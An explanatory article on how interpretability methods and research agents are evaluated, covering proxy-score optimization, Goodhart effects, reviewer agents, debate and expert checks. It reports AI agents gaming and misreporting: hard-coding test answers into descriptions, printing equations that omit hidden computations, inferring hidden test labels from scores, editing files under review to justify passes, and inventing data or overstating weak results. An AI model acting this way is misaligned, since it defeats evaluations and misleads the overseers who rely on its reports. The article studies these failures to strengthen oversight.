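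Such experiments provide answers that a program can check. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The correct answer was yes if the measured change was at least 50 points and no if it was at most 15, and they dropped cases in between. Opus worked either from the transcript alone or with up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE.

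None of the tools helped. On 1,294 questions about Gemma-3-27B, they changed the AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The researchers also found no benefit on a second model, or with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor. Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, also without success. The tools did influence the answers, sometimes improving them, but at other times they misled the predictor or left out information it needed.

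Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviors are easier because they produce anomalies. If a model is hiding a secret word, an agent can look for a concept that is active in the model but absent from the prompt. But the cause of a natural behavior is often already visible in the prompt, as the parameter names were. The agent has to establish that this cause produced the behavior, and the tools' output rarely stated the connection. An LLM judge found that the NLA's output explicitly stated cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that had changed a behavior.

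The test didn't let the agent steer the model or patch its activations, because this would have come close to running the experiment whose result the agent was supposed to predict. The test therefore shows nothing about those methods. Anyone with access to the model could also have answered the questions by editing the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues see their result mainly as a warning about cases where no such check exists, such as deciding whether unspoken evaluation awareness caused a behavior. The warning may not fully apply there, because a belief the model never mentions is missing from the transcript, as a planted secret is.

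Supporters of these tools often recommend them for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers then check in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues questioned this use too. They described four behaviors from the NLA paper to two older Claude models and asked them to guess the causes. For every behavior and model, the cause that the NLA had pointed to was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had answered English prompts in Russian because of faulty training examples. Claude Opus 4.5 guessed this cause first in 3 of 10 attempts and within three guesses in 6 of 10. The test covered only four cases, and the people describing the behaviors knew the answers, which may have shaped their wording. The results suggest that an NLA would often be more valuable if it could show which of several obvious hypotheses was right.

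### When useful and true come apart

A method can predict a model's behavior well without describing its mechanism. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own responses. The trained models did much better than before and came close to Claude Opus 4.8. To test whether a model had any advantage in predicting itself, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on each other's behavior as well as their own. Each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the researchers found no evidence that either model was using special access to its own internals. Such a predictor could help someone who only needs to know what a prompt edit will do, but it doesn't explain how the model works.

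An explanation can also be true and have no uplift. Zhong and colleagues proved a limit that makes this precise. Let Y be the model's decision on a new input X, D the examples an agent has already seen, V the model's own explanation, and W the output of an interpretability tool. Then

best accuracy with W − best accuracy without W ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the information that the tool adds about the decision beyond everything else the agent has. If the model has already stated its full rule truthfully, I is zero, and even a perfect account of its internals can't improve the predictions.

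Uplift depends on the agent as well as the tool. Suppose a tool raises an agent's accuracy from 70% to 75%. A stronger agent that reaches 75% from the transcript alone might gain nothing from the same tool, even though its output is just as accurate. A correct description of thousands of neurons could also score badly if it is too long for the agent to use. A low score is a reason not to use a tool for that task, but not evidence that the tool's descriptions are false.

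The difference between usefulness and understanding matters least when people can measure the result they want in the conditions where they will use the method. For instance, developers who steer a model to make it less sycophantic can test whether it flatters users less. They have to keep testing, however. Barez and colleagues note that steering directions often work less well on tasks that differ from the examples used to find them, and that no error message appears when a direction stops working.

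Understanding matters much more when someone wants to claim that a model has no dangerous mechanism. Researchers often search a more interpretable stand-in for the model, such as one built from SAE features. If they find no mechanism for deception there, the original may still have one, because the stand-in may compute its output differently. A detector can also miss deception. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark of such statements and still miss a model that deceives people strategically.

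How widely a method is useful also depends on the tasks used to develop it. According to the 2025 proposal, its methods should help distinguish a model that is deliberately underperforming from one that simply fails, since some of the tasks involve finding out what a model can do. The proposal is less optimistic about detecting a model that schemes toward a distant goal, if carrying out its plan would take ten times as long as anything in those tasks.

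## What happens when an agent optimizes a proxy score?

The 2025 proposal for automated interpretability rules out LLM judges because methods would learn the judges' biases, but every proxy score has errors that an agent might learn. Even a score that is right on average can mislead people who use it to choose the best candidate, because the highest score is probably too high.

### The best of many candidates

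Suppose an agent proposes many explanations, and an explanation with true quality V gets the score

U = V + X

where X is the scoring error. In the simplest case, V and X are independent, and each is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The score favors no one and has a correlation of 0.71 with quality. But quality and error contribute equally to high scores, so explanations that score u have an average quality of only

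E[V | U = u] = u/2

The table shows what happens on average when the agent submits the explanation with the highest score.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Quality of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The longer search finds a better explanation, but that explanation's score also overstates its quality by more. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this overstatement the regressional form of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

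So far the agent has proposed explanations without seeing its scores. A real agent sees them and tries more of whatever raised them. If exploiting a flaw in the scorer is easier than writing a better explanation, the agent's candidates will come to differ more in error than in quality. With an error variance of 4 instead of 1, the top-scoring of 100 candidates scores about 5.6 but has a true quality of only 1.1. Researchers can average out luck by measuring again, but a flaw in the scorer raises the score every time. The agent may even sacrifice quality to exploit the flaw, for example by filling an explanation with answers to the test.

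### Rare but very large errors

Very large errors almost never occur in a normal distribution. Suppose instead that the score is exact for most candidates, but 1 in 1,000 uses a trick that adds 10 points. Among 100 candidates, usually none uses the trick, and the winner's true quality averages about 2.3. Among 10,000, about ten use it and outscore everyone else. The winner is the best of those ten, with a true quality of about 1.5, so searching 100 times as many candidates gives a worse result.

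If the error distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that even larger errors exist but are rarer still, longer searches will keep finding them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes accepting only candidates that score above a threshold. It proves that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the accepted candidates falls back to that of the whole pool as the threshold rises. If the errors are normally distributed instead, average quality keeps rising as long as quality has no upper limit.

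Optimizing a proxy score can make the outcome worse than average. According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), some heavy-tailed errors make the score negatively correlated with the goal, so further optimization does harm. Quality and error are rarely independent in practice, but Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, found that dependence between them doesn't change the basic picture when both have light tails. They also constructed an example with heavy-tailed error in which too much optimization does harm.

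Heavy tails aren't inevitable. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which predict how much people will like a text, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. Many interpretability scores can't exceed 1, so their errors can't grow without limit. But a trick that earns a perfect score still ranks above every honest explanation that scores lower.

### Better scores for the same explanations

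Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how much someone can raise an explanation score without improving the explanation. They studied explanations that highlight the words behind a model's decision, such as whether a film review is positive. If f is the model's confidence in its original answer, two common scores are

sufficiency = f(highlighted words only) − f(full text)

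comprehensiveness = f(full text) − f(text without the highlighted words)

If the model is 70% confident in "positive" and 40% confident after someone deletes the highlighted words, comprehensiveness is 0.3.

Texts with deleted words look unusual, so a program can learn to recognize them. Hsia and colleagues put such a program in front of the model. It passed complete reviews to the model unchanged. When it detected a review without its highlighted words, it assigned the original answer almost no confidence, and when it detected only the highlighted words, it assigned full confidence. The predictions and explanations for complete reviews stayed the same, but comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for one explanation method. For randomly highlighted words it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that the best explanation method scored without the added program.

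In tests, simple codes got optimal scores on EVAL-X, a set of metrics designed to catch explanations that covertly encode the answer. For example, a method can highlight a period for every positive review and a comma for every negative one.

The first trick requires control over the model's output, so an agent could use it if it also builds or retrains the model, but not if it only writes explanations. Circuit tests have a similar weakness, since a model with most of its parts ablated is also in an unusual state. Mahale used circuit versions of both scores and reported their results separately, citing Hsia and colleagues as one reason. The same rule for accepting circuits rejected 0.3% of the analyses when applied to comprehensiveness and 78% when applied to sufficiency.

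### Agents that improve SAEs and probes

Research agents can also overfit a score without cheating. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a researcher asked Claude Opus 4.6 to improve SAEs on artificial data built from about 16,000 known features. The main score, F1, measures how well the SAE's features fire when the true ones do. Claude raised it from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, which matched the score of classifiers trained on the correct answers. Claude adapted one of its ideas from an algorithm in a 2010 paper the researcher had never heard of.

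The new algorithm refines the SAE's first guess at which features are active. Claude got the best results with one round of refinement. With more than three rounds, the SAE explained more of the variance in the activations but tracked the true features less well. Researchers who train SAEs on real language models don't know the true features and often judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs the activations, so they could have mistaken this for progress.

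The gains have not clearly carried over to language models. The refinement seemed to break language-model SAEs at the strength that had worked best, and at lower strengths the researcher couldn't distinguish its effect from noise. Testing one change properly could cost over $1,000. The researcher suspects that Claude optimized too closely for the one artificial dataset and that some of the gains were noise.

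In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A commenter on the SAE post quotes their admission that a large early improvement came from "climbing randomness". One of AlphaEvolve's designs still beat the other baselines on held-out test data. The researchers also found that picking the luckiest of many random starts sometimes yields a probe that does better on the test data too.

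Training natural language autoencoders (NLAs) optimizes a reconstruction score even more directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the writing got steadily worse during training, which didn't surprise them because nothing rewarded good writing. They think enough optimization would probably turn the descriptions into a code that people can't read, although their main runs showed little sign of this.

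### Agentic-imodels

In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had agents optimize interpretability itself. The agents wrote new kinds of predictive models for tables of data, rather than explaining existing neural networks. Such a model might predict a house's price from its size and location. Each model had to print a description of itself that an LLM could use to answer questions.

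For each question, a program generates artificial data from a known formula and fits the model to it. GPT-4o then receives only the printed description and a question, such as what the model predicts when x₀ = 2 and the other inputs are 0. Other questions ask which input matters most, or what value of an input would produce a given prediction. A program marks the answers, allowing a small numerical error. The interpretability score is the share GPT-4o gets right.

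Claude Code or Codex repeatedly edited the model's code, trying to improve both this score and the accuracy of predictions on 65 other datasets. The agents worked with 43 questions, and the researchers held back 157. Nine runs produced 467 models. Among existing methods, ordinary linear regression was the most interpretable, scoring 69% on the held-out questions, while TabPFN was the most accurate but scored 17%. One of the agents' models, HingeEBM, scored 71% and predicted almost as well as TabPFN.

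Some of the agents' models did much worse on the held-out questions than on the original 43. The researchers found that many of these models had the answers to the original questions written into their descriptions, which the instructions had forbidden. This was most common when Codex ran at its highest reasoning effort. Among the models in four of the runs, excluding those with the largest drops, the two scores had a correlation of 0.65. The correlation with those models included was probably lower.

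The held-out questions could not reveal a different problem, which the paper calls "display-predict decoupling". HingeEBM first fits a fairly simple model and prints an approximate equation for it. If enough of the variation remains unexplained, it adds a second, more complicated model that improves the predictions but never appears in the description. In the paper's own example, the data follow

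y = 2x₀ + 0.5x₁ + f(x₂) + noise

where f has a slope of 1.5 for positive x₂ and 0.3 for negative x₂. HingeEBM prints

y = 1.9688x₀ + 0.5194x₁ + 1.5351x₂ − 0.1190

and labels it a ridge regression, a standard linear method. When x₂ is 2 and the other inputs are 0, the equation gives 2.95, close to the true 3. When x₂ is −2, it gives −3.19, although the true value is −0.6. The hidden part of the model captures the change in slope, so someone who reads the equation will be wrong about both the data and the model's predictions.

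At least four of the ten models that the paper highlights make predictions using computations they don't print. One of them has the highest held-out score of the ten, 80%. This is possible because interpretability and accuracy are scored on different data. A model can score well on interpretability with a short equation that works on simple artificial data, and score well on accuracy with unprinted computations that help on the other 65 datasets. Neither score measures whether the printed equation matches the model's predictions on those datasets, but a program could do so by running the equation and the model and measuring the difference between their outputs.

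The descriptions may still be useful. Singh and colleagues gave a package of ten evolved models to four data-analysis agents, and GPT-4o rated the agents' reports 8% to 73% higher than before, using human experts' analyses as the standard. When the agents were pointed to existing packages of interpretable models instead, the ratings changed by only a few percent. An equation that leaves out part of the model can still help an agent report which inputs matter and in which direction. The interpretability score also doesn't measure whether people, as opposed to LLMs, would understand the descriptions.

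### Held-out scores and several proxies

Scoring the winner a second time gives a less biased estimate of its quality. In the example with normal errors, the winner among 100 candidates has a first score of 3.5, but a second score with an independent error would average 1.8, its true quality. This works only if nobody uses the second score to choose a candidate, because an agent that can see held-out results and try again is optimizing those results too.

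In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested this defense on a different research problem, training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. Claude agents recovered 97% of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong one trained on correct labels, while two researchers who spent a week tuning older methods recovered 23%. But the agents also exploited the evaluator. They kept the random seeds that happened to score best, and they worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. On math problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often right. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

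Some shortcuts also worked on test data chosen to be different in kind, so that data did not catch them. Entirely new datasets were a stronger test. One of two promising methods carried over to both math and coding, while the other failed on coding. When the researchers tried another of the agents' best methods on a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

Another approach is to give agents one score to optimize and use a separate score to choose which agents to keep. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that does this as it rewrites its own research agents. On 38 held-out programming tasks, the agents gamed the score 55% of the time at the start and 32% after many rewrites. The experiment doesn't show which rewrites reduced the gaming, or whether separating the scores helped.

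Researchers can also combine several proxies. If four scores have independent errors, each with a variance of 1, choosing the best of 100 candidates by the average score gives a true quality of 2.2, compared with 1.8 for a single score. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the gain almost disappears. Singh and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 and then with Claude Haiku 4.5, and the new scores had correlations of 0.83 and 0.85 with the old ones. This shows that the results don't depend on one LLM's quirks. But all three LLMs received the same descriptions, so none could detect what a description left out.

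A different kind of proxy is more informative. For example, Tan and colleagues scored the agents' SAE features on steering and found a large gap between them and the experts' features, which selectivity had barely shown.

### Random controls, fewer tries and expert checks

Random controls can expose a score that doesn't measure what researchers want. When randomly highlighted words score 0.65 on comprehensiveness, a high score isn't evidence of a good explanation. The control also needs as many tries as the agent had. If every candidate had a quality of zero, the best of 100 would still score about 2.5 through error alone, and would seem impressive compared with a single random candidate.

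A poorly matched control can also mislead. In Mahale's study, statements derived from discovered circuits differed in 73% of pairs, compared with 68% for random circuits, so the discovered circuits looked less stable. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the discovered circuits looked more stable. Large random circuits had lowered the rate for random circuits because they touch every component of the model and therefore always produce the same statement.

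Limiting the number of tries helps only with some errors. In the example with normal errors, stopping at 100 candidates instead of 10,000 lowers the winner's true quality from 2.7 to 1.8. In the example with the 10-point trick, the same limit raises true quality from 1.5 to 2.3. Researchers rarely know which case they are in. Wen and colleagues found that a limit suppressed gaming only when it was very strict, for example about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

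An alternative is to search widely but not automatically choose the top scorer. *Embedded Agency* points out that a random choice from a set of options is unlikely to have a large error if such errors are rare in that set. Suppose a researcher picks at random from the top 100 of the 10,000 candidates in the trick example. About ten of those 100 use the trick, and the expected quality of the pick is about 2.4, compared with 1.5 for the top scorer. This argument is theoretical, and choosing at random gives up some quality when the score is accurate.

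Expert checks uncovered the recited answers in Agentic-imodels, but none of these studies compared searches with and without regular checks. It matters which results the experts check, because ten random candidates from the 10,000 would have only about a 1% chance of including one that uses the trick. An expert who checked the ten or so with suspiciously high scores could find every candidate that uses it, and rejecting those would leave a winner with a true quality of about 3.9. However, the expert would have to recognize the trick, and a printed equation that leaves out part of a model can look just like a complete one.

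## What can people check when no score settles the matter?

When no score shows whether an explanation is right, people can still check the plan, code and raw results. These contain more evidence than the finished explanation, and an expert who reads only the explanation may not notice what it leaves out. Checking them can also expose an agent that gives the published answer without doing the research.

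### Checking the research process

Tan's group built MechEvalAgent to review other agents. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested it on 30 interpretability projects. In ten, an agent tried to replicate a known result, and in another ten, an agent explored an open question. Human researchers carried out the last ten.

MechEvalAgent answers a list of yes-or-no questions. It judges coherence by checking whether the code follows the plan and whether the results support the conclusions. It judges reproducibility by checking whether the code runs and having a fresh agent repeat the work from the plan and code. The fresh agent doesn't see the report, so it can't copy the conclusions. MechEvalAgent judges generalizability by testing the finding on a new input and a new model, and any new method on a similar task.

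One expert answered the same questions for each project. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 failures the experts found and reported 51 others. In an IOI replication, the agent being evaluated wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's logit difference. In a project on acronyms, the report gave a correlation of 0.66 but the rerun gave 0.72, because the agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. Tan describes another agent whose "validation" of a circuit only checked whether a component was on the list the agent had started from.

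The experts noticed some interpretation problems that MechEvalAgent missed. For example, one report presented a neuron's effect of +0.13 as an average over a whole multilingual task, but the figure came from translation alone. The experts also made mistakes. One criticized an agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without a reason, but the code switched only after another model failed to load.

Some of the 51 extra failures may be false alarms, because Bai and colleagues counted a failure if any of three runs reported it. The experts, all co-authors of the study, rated the quality of only one run. MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of checks, but that is weak evidence that it works. With about 20 checks per project, 87 failures would be only about 15% of the experts' verdicts, so a reviewer that passed everything would have agreed with them about as often. The 67 failures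 it caught are better evidence. Versions that couldn't run the code agreed with the experts only about 45% of the time, partly because they marked too much of the work as failing.

By contrast, the full version tended to give a pass when a question was ambiguous, and in early runs it sometimes edited the files under review to justify the pass. Stricter prompts nearly stopped this.

An ordinary program can check, without a language model, whether the code runs, whether repeated runs agree, and whether a new result is within 5% of the original. Comparing a plan with the code requires interpretation. The generalization checks are the weakest, because one successful example is enough to pass. MechEvalAgent sometimes checked only whether early layers had a similar function in another model, which the experts considered insufficient.

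### Saying in advance what would refute a claim

Careful work can still produce a claim too vague to test. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A claim is falsifiable if some test could show it is wrong. It is reproducible if repeated analyses find the same mechanism, including on inputs unlike the original ones. It is predictive if it specifies what should happen under unexamined conditions. Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods, including SAEs and probes, and conclude that none clearly meets all three standards.

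They imagine a translation model whose training data mention only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that is active for these doctors could represent either the profession or the gender. More sentences about male doctors won't distinguish the two, but a sentence about a female doctor would, because the neuron should be active for her only if it represents the profession.

Researchers can apply the same standards to head 9.9, one of the name movers in IOI. Suppose the claim is that this head raises the logit of whichever name it attends to most. A rival explanation is that it promotes the recipient regardless of where it attends. Before running any experiments, a researcher could write down these tests (the 90% thresholds are only examples):

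| Standard | Test | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiable | Make the head attend to the subject instead of the recipient | It still promotes the recipient |
| Falsifiable | Keep its attention fixed, but give it another name's activation to copy | It doesn't promote the new name |
| Reproducible | Have a second analyst repeat both tests with new names, verbs and word orders | Either test succeeds in under 90% of sentences |
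| Predictive | For sentences with three people, predict the promoted name from attention alone | Under 90% of the predictions are right |

The researcher should also run the tests on other heads, because passing them would be weak evidence about head 9.9 if most heads passed. Ablating head 9.9 and looking at the model's final answer would be a poor test, because the backup name movers could hide the effect. The tests should measure what the head itself adds to the logits.

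A program can run every test in the table, but a person has to choose the claim, the rival and the thresholds. Even if the claim passed, it would not explain why the head normally attends to the recipient.

### How agents misread their own results

Agreeing on the criteria in advance also makes it harder to present bad results as good. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) says that agents tend to be too optimistic. When an agent can't get the data it needs, it may invent some and plot the trend it expected. Agents have described an F1 score of 0.5 as "meaningful signal", emphasized the one input in 100 that gave a positive result, and accepted 100% accuracy caused by a bug as a breakthrough. Goodfire doesn't report how often these things happened, and it expects many of them to become less common as models improve.

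Reviewers can't correct for this just by discounting favorable results. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that their agents hid or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better. Instead, the agents gave up on promising ideas too early.

Goodfire uses other agents to critique experiments, during or after the run. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in experiment code by Claude Sonnet 4. Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest a limit to this approach. Their AI reviewers mixed the most serious flaws with minor complaints, and the agents gave them all similar weight. So a critic can produce a useful list of problems, but a person may still have to decide which ones matter.

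Goodfire also lets several agents work on the same question and treats agreement between them as a kind of replication, although agents that use the same model may make the same mistakes.

Like Tan, Goodfire sees human review as the main bottleneck. Its agents record code, results and notes in a single notebook to make review easier. The company now sells a research agent called Silico. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's Dan Balsam compares the user to a scientist who supervises a hundred graduate students and can look at the code behind any result. Balsam is describing his own company's product, and he gives no error rates.

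Silico's $1,000 monthly subscription pays for about five to ten autonomous experiments a week. Bai and colleagues' experts needed an average of 2.2 hours to check each project, and over three hours for projects by human researchers. At 2.2 hours each, checking Silico's experiments would take 11 to 22 hours a week. MechEvalAgent usually took less than 30 minutes to check an agent's project and about an hour to check a human researcher's.

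### Debate and persuasion

A reviewer short of time may trust an explanation because it is well written. Debate is meant to make this less likely by having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on claims about unfamiliar science and technology. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer and the judge could question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change.

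The judges chose between two statements, so guessing would be right half the time, and even after a debate they did only modestly better than that. Groups of people did better, going from 45.8% to 65.3% with weighted voting. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. When panels of similar judges discussed their answers, those in a correct minority abandoned their answer more often than those in a wrong minority adopted the right one. The reverse happened in diverse panels.

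Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a possible reason for mixed results. They had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to coding and logic problems. Adding a critic improved the verdicts for three of five pairs of models. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. The judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. A single critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

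Neither study tested interpretability, but some interpretability claims allow the kind of criticism that helped. A critic could propose a sentence in which head 9.9 attends to a name without promoting it, and a program could run the model on that sentence to check. But if the critic objects that features would explain the behavior better than heads, no single experiment can settle the argument.

### Expert panels

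Experts can consider objections of that kind, but their verdicts vary. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis and colleagues recount that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. In the TASTE study, discussing research proposals in pairs raised agreement about them, but agreement alone doesn't show that a verdict is right.

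Peer-reviewed papers have also contradicted each other. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two that explained the same mechanism in incompatible ways. A third paper later found that both explanations were partly right but that the methods behind them had made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can add replications, criticisms and negative results at any time, and gradually turn what they learn into guidelines. They warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor. Nobody has measured whether such a platform would improve the field's conclusions.

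### Reporting several defensible analyses

Researchers can also measure how much a conclusion depends on the analyst. Mahale proposes that anyone who files an interpretability claim with a regulator should first list all the settings a competent analyst could defend. They should then run every combination, as in the IOI study. If N analyses produce a statement about the mechanism and n of them produce the most common one, the agreement is

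π* = n / N

The claim is acceptable if π* is at least 1 − α, where α is the share of disagreement the regulator will tolerate. For IOI in GPT-2 Small, π* was 41%, far below the 80% that Mahale's loosest standard requires. Fixing the most influential setting, the score used to evaluate circuits, would reduce the chance that two analyses give different statements only from 73% to 59%. Mahale drafted two abstracts before the main run, one for each possible outcome, so that neither result could be presented as a surprise.

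The sensitivity extends beyond GPT-2 Small. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that two versions of a discovery method found IOI circuits in a Llama model that overlapped by only about 7%. *CIRCUS* (2026) searches for a circuit under many settings and labels each connection as core, contingent or noise, depending on how often it appears. A person can then see which parts of the circuit depend on the analyst's choices.

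High agreement doesn't make a claim true or useful. Nearly every analysis would support the claim that some attention heads contribute to IOI, but that claim is not very informative. The analyses could also agree on a false claim because they share a flaw.

AI agents make it easier to run many analyses, but the agents can disagree. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents tested hypotheses on data and disagreed much as human teams do, mostly because of a few choices of method. Their estimates moved much closer together after they saw the five top-rated reports. They may have converged on better methods or just copied those reports.

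*ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes an experiment in which 86% of AI analysts' reports passed an independent AI review of their methods. Their conclusions still varied about as much as those of human teams, and changing the model or its assigned persona could shift them. These studies concern data analysis in general, but they show that sound methods can lead to different answers. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that someone could run many agents and report only the answer they like, and that too many poorly justified analyses can hide a real effect. Listing the analyses in advance and reporting all of them helps prevent selective reporting, but someone must still judge which analyses are justified well enough to list.

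### Dividing the checks between programs and people

| Question | A program can do | A program can prepare for a person | Left to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent do what it reported? | Rerun the code and compare the numbers | Apparent mismatches between plan, code and report | Whether a mismatch undermines the conclusion |
| Could the claim have failed? | Run the agreed tests and controls | Rival explanations and possible counterexamples | Which rivals to test and what would count as refutation |
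| Does the finding extend to new cases? | Repeat the tests on chosen inputs and models | Suggestions for new cases | Whether the cases are different enough |
| Does it depend on the analyst? | Run all the listed analyses and count the conclusions | Published alternatives for each setting | Which alternatives are defensible |
| Is the explanation good enough? | Nothing that settles it | A list of known gaps and objections | Whether the gaps matter for the intended use |

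Most of the work in the third column requires a language model, so whoever receives it has to expect errors and omissions. Bai and colleagues suggest looking closely at cases where repeated runs of MechEvalAgent disagree. Experts should also examine a random sample of work that passed every time, because a reviewing agent can miss the same flaw in every run.
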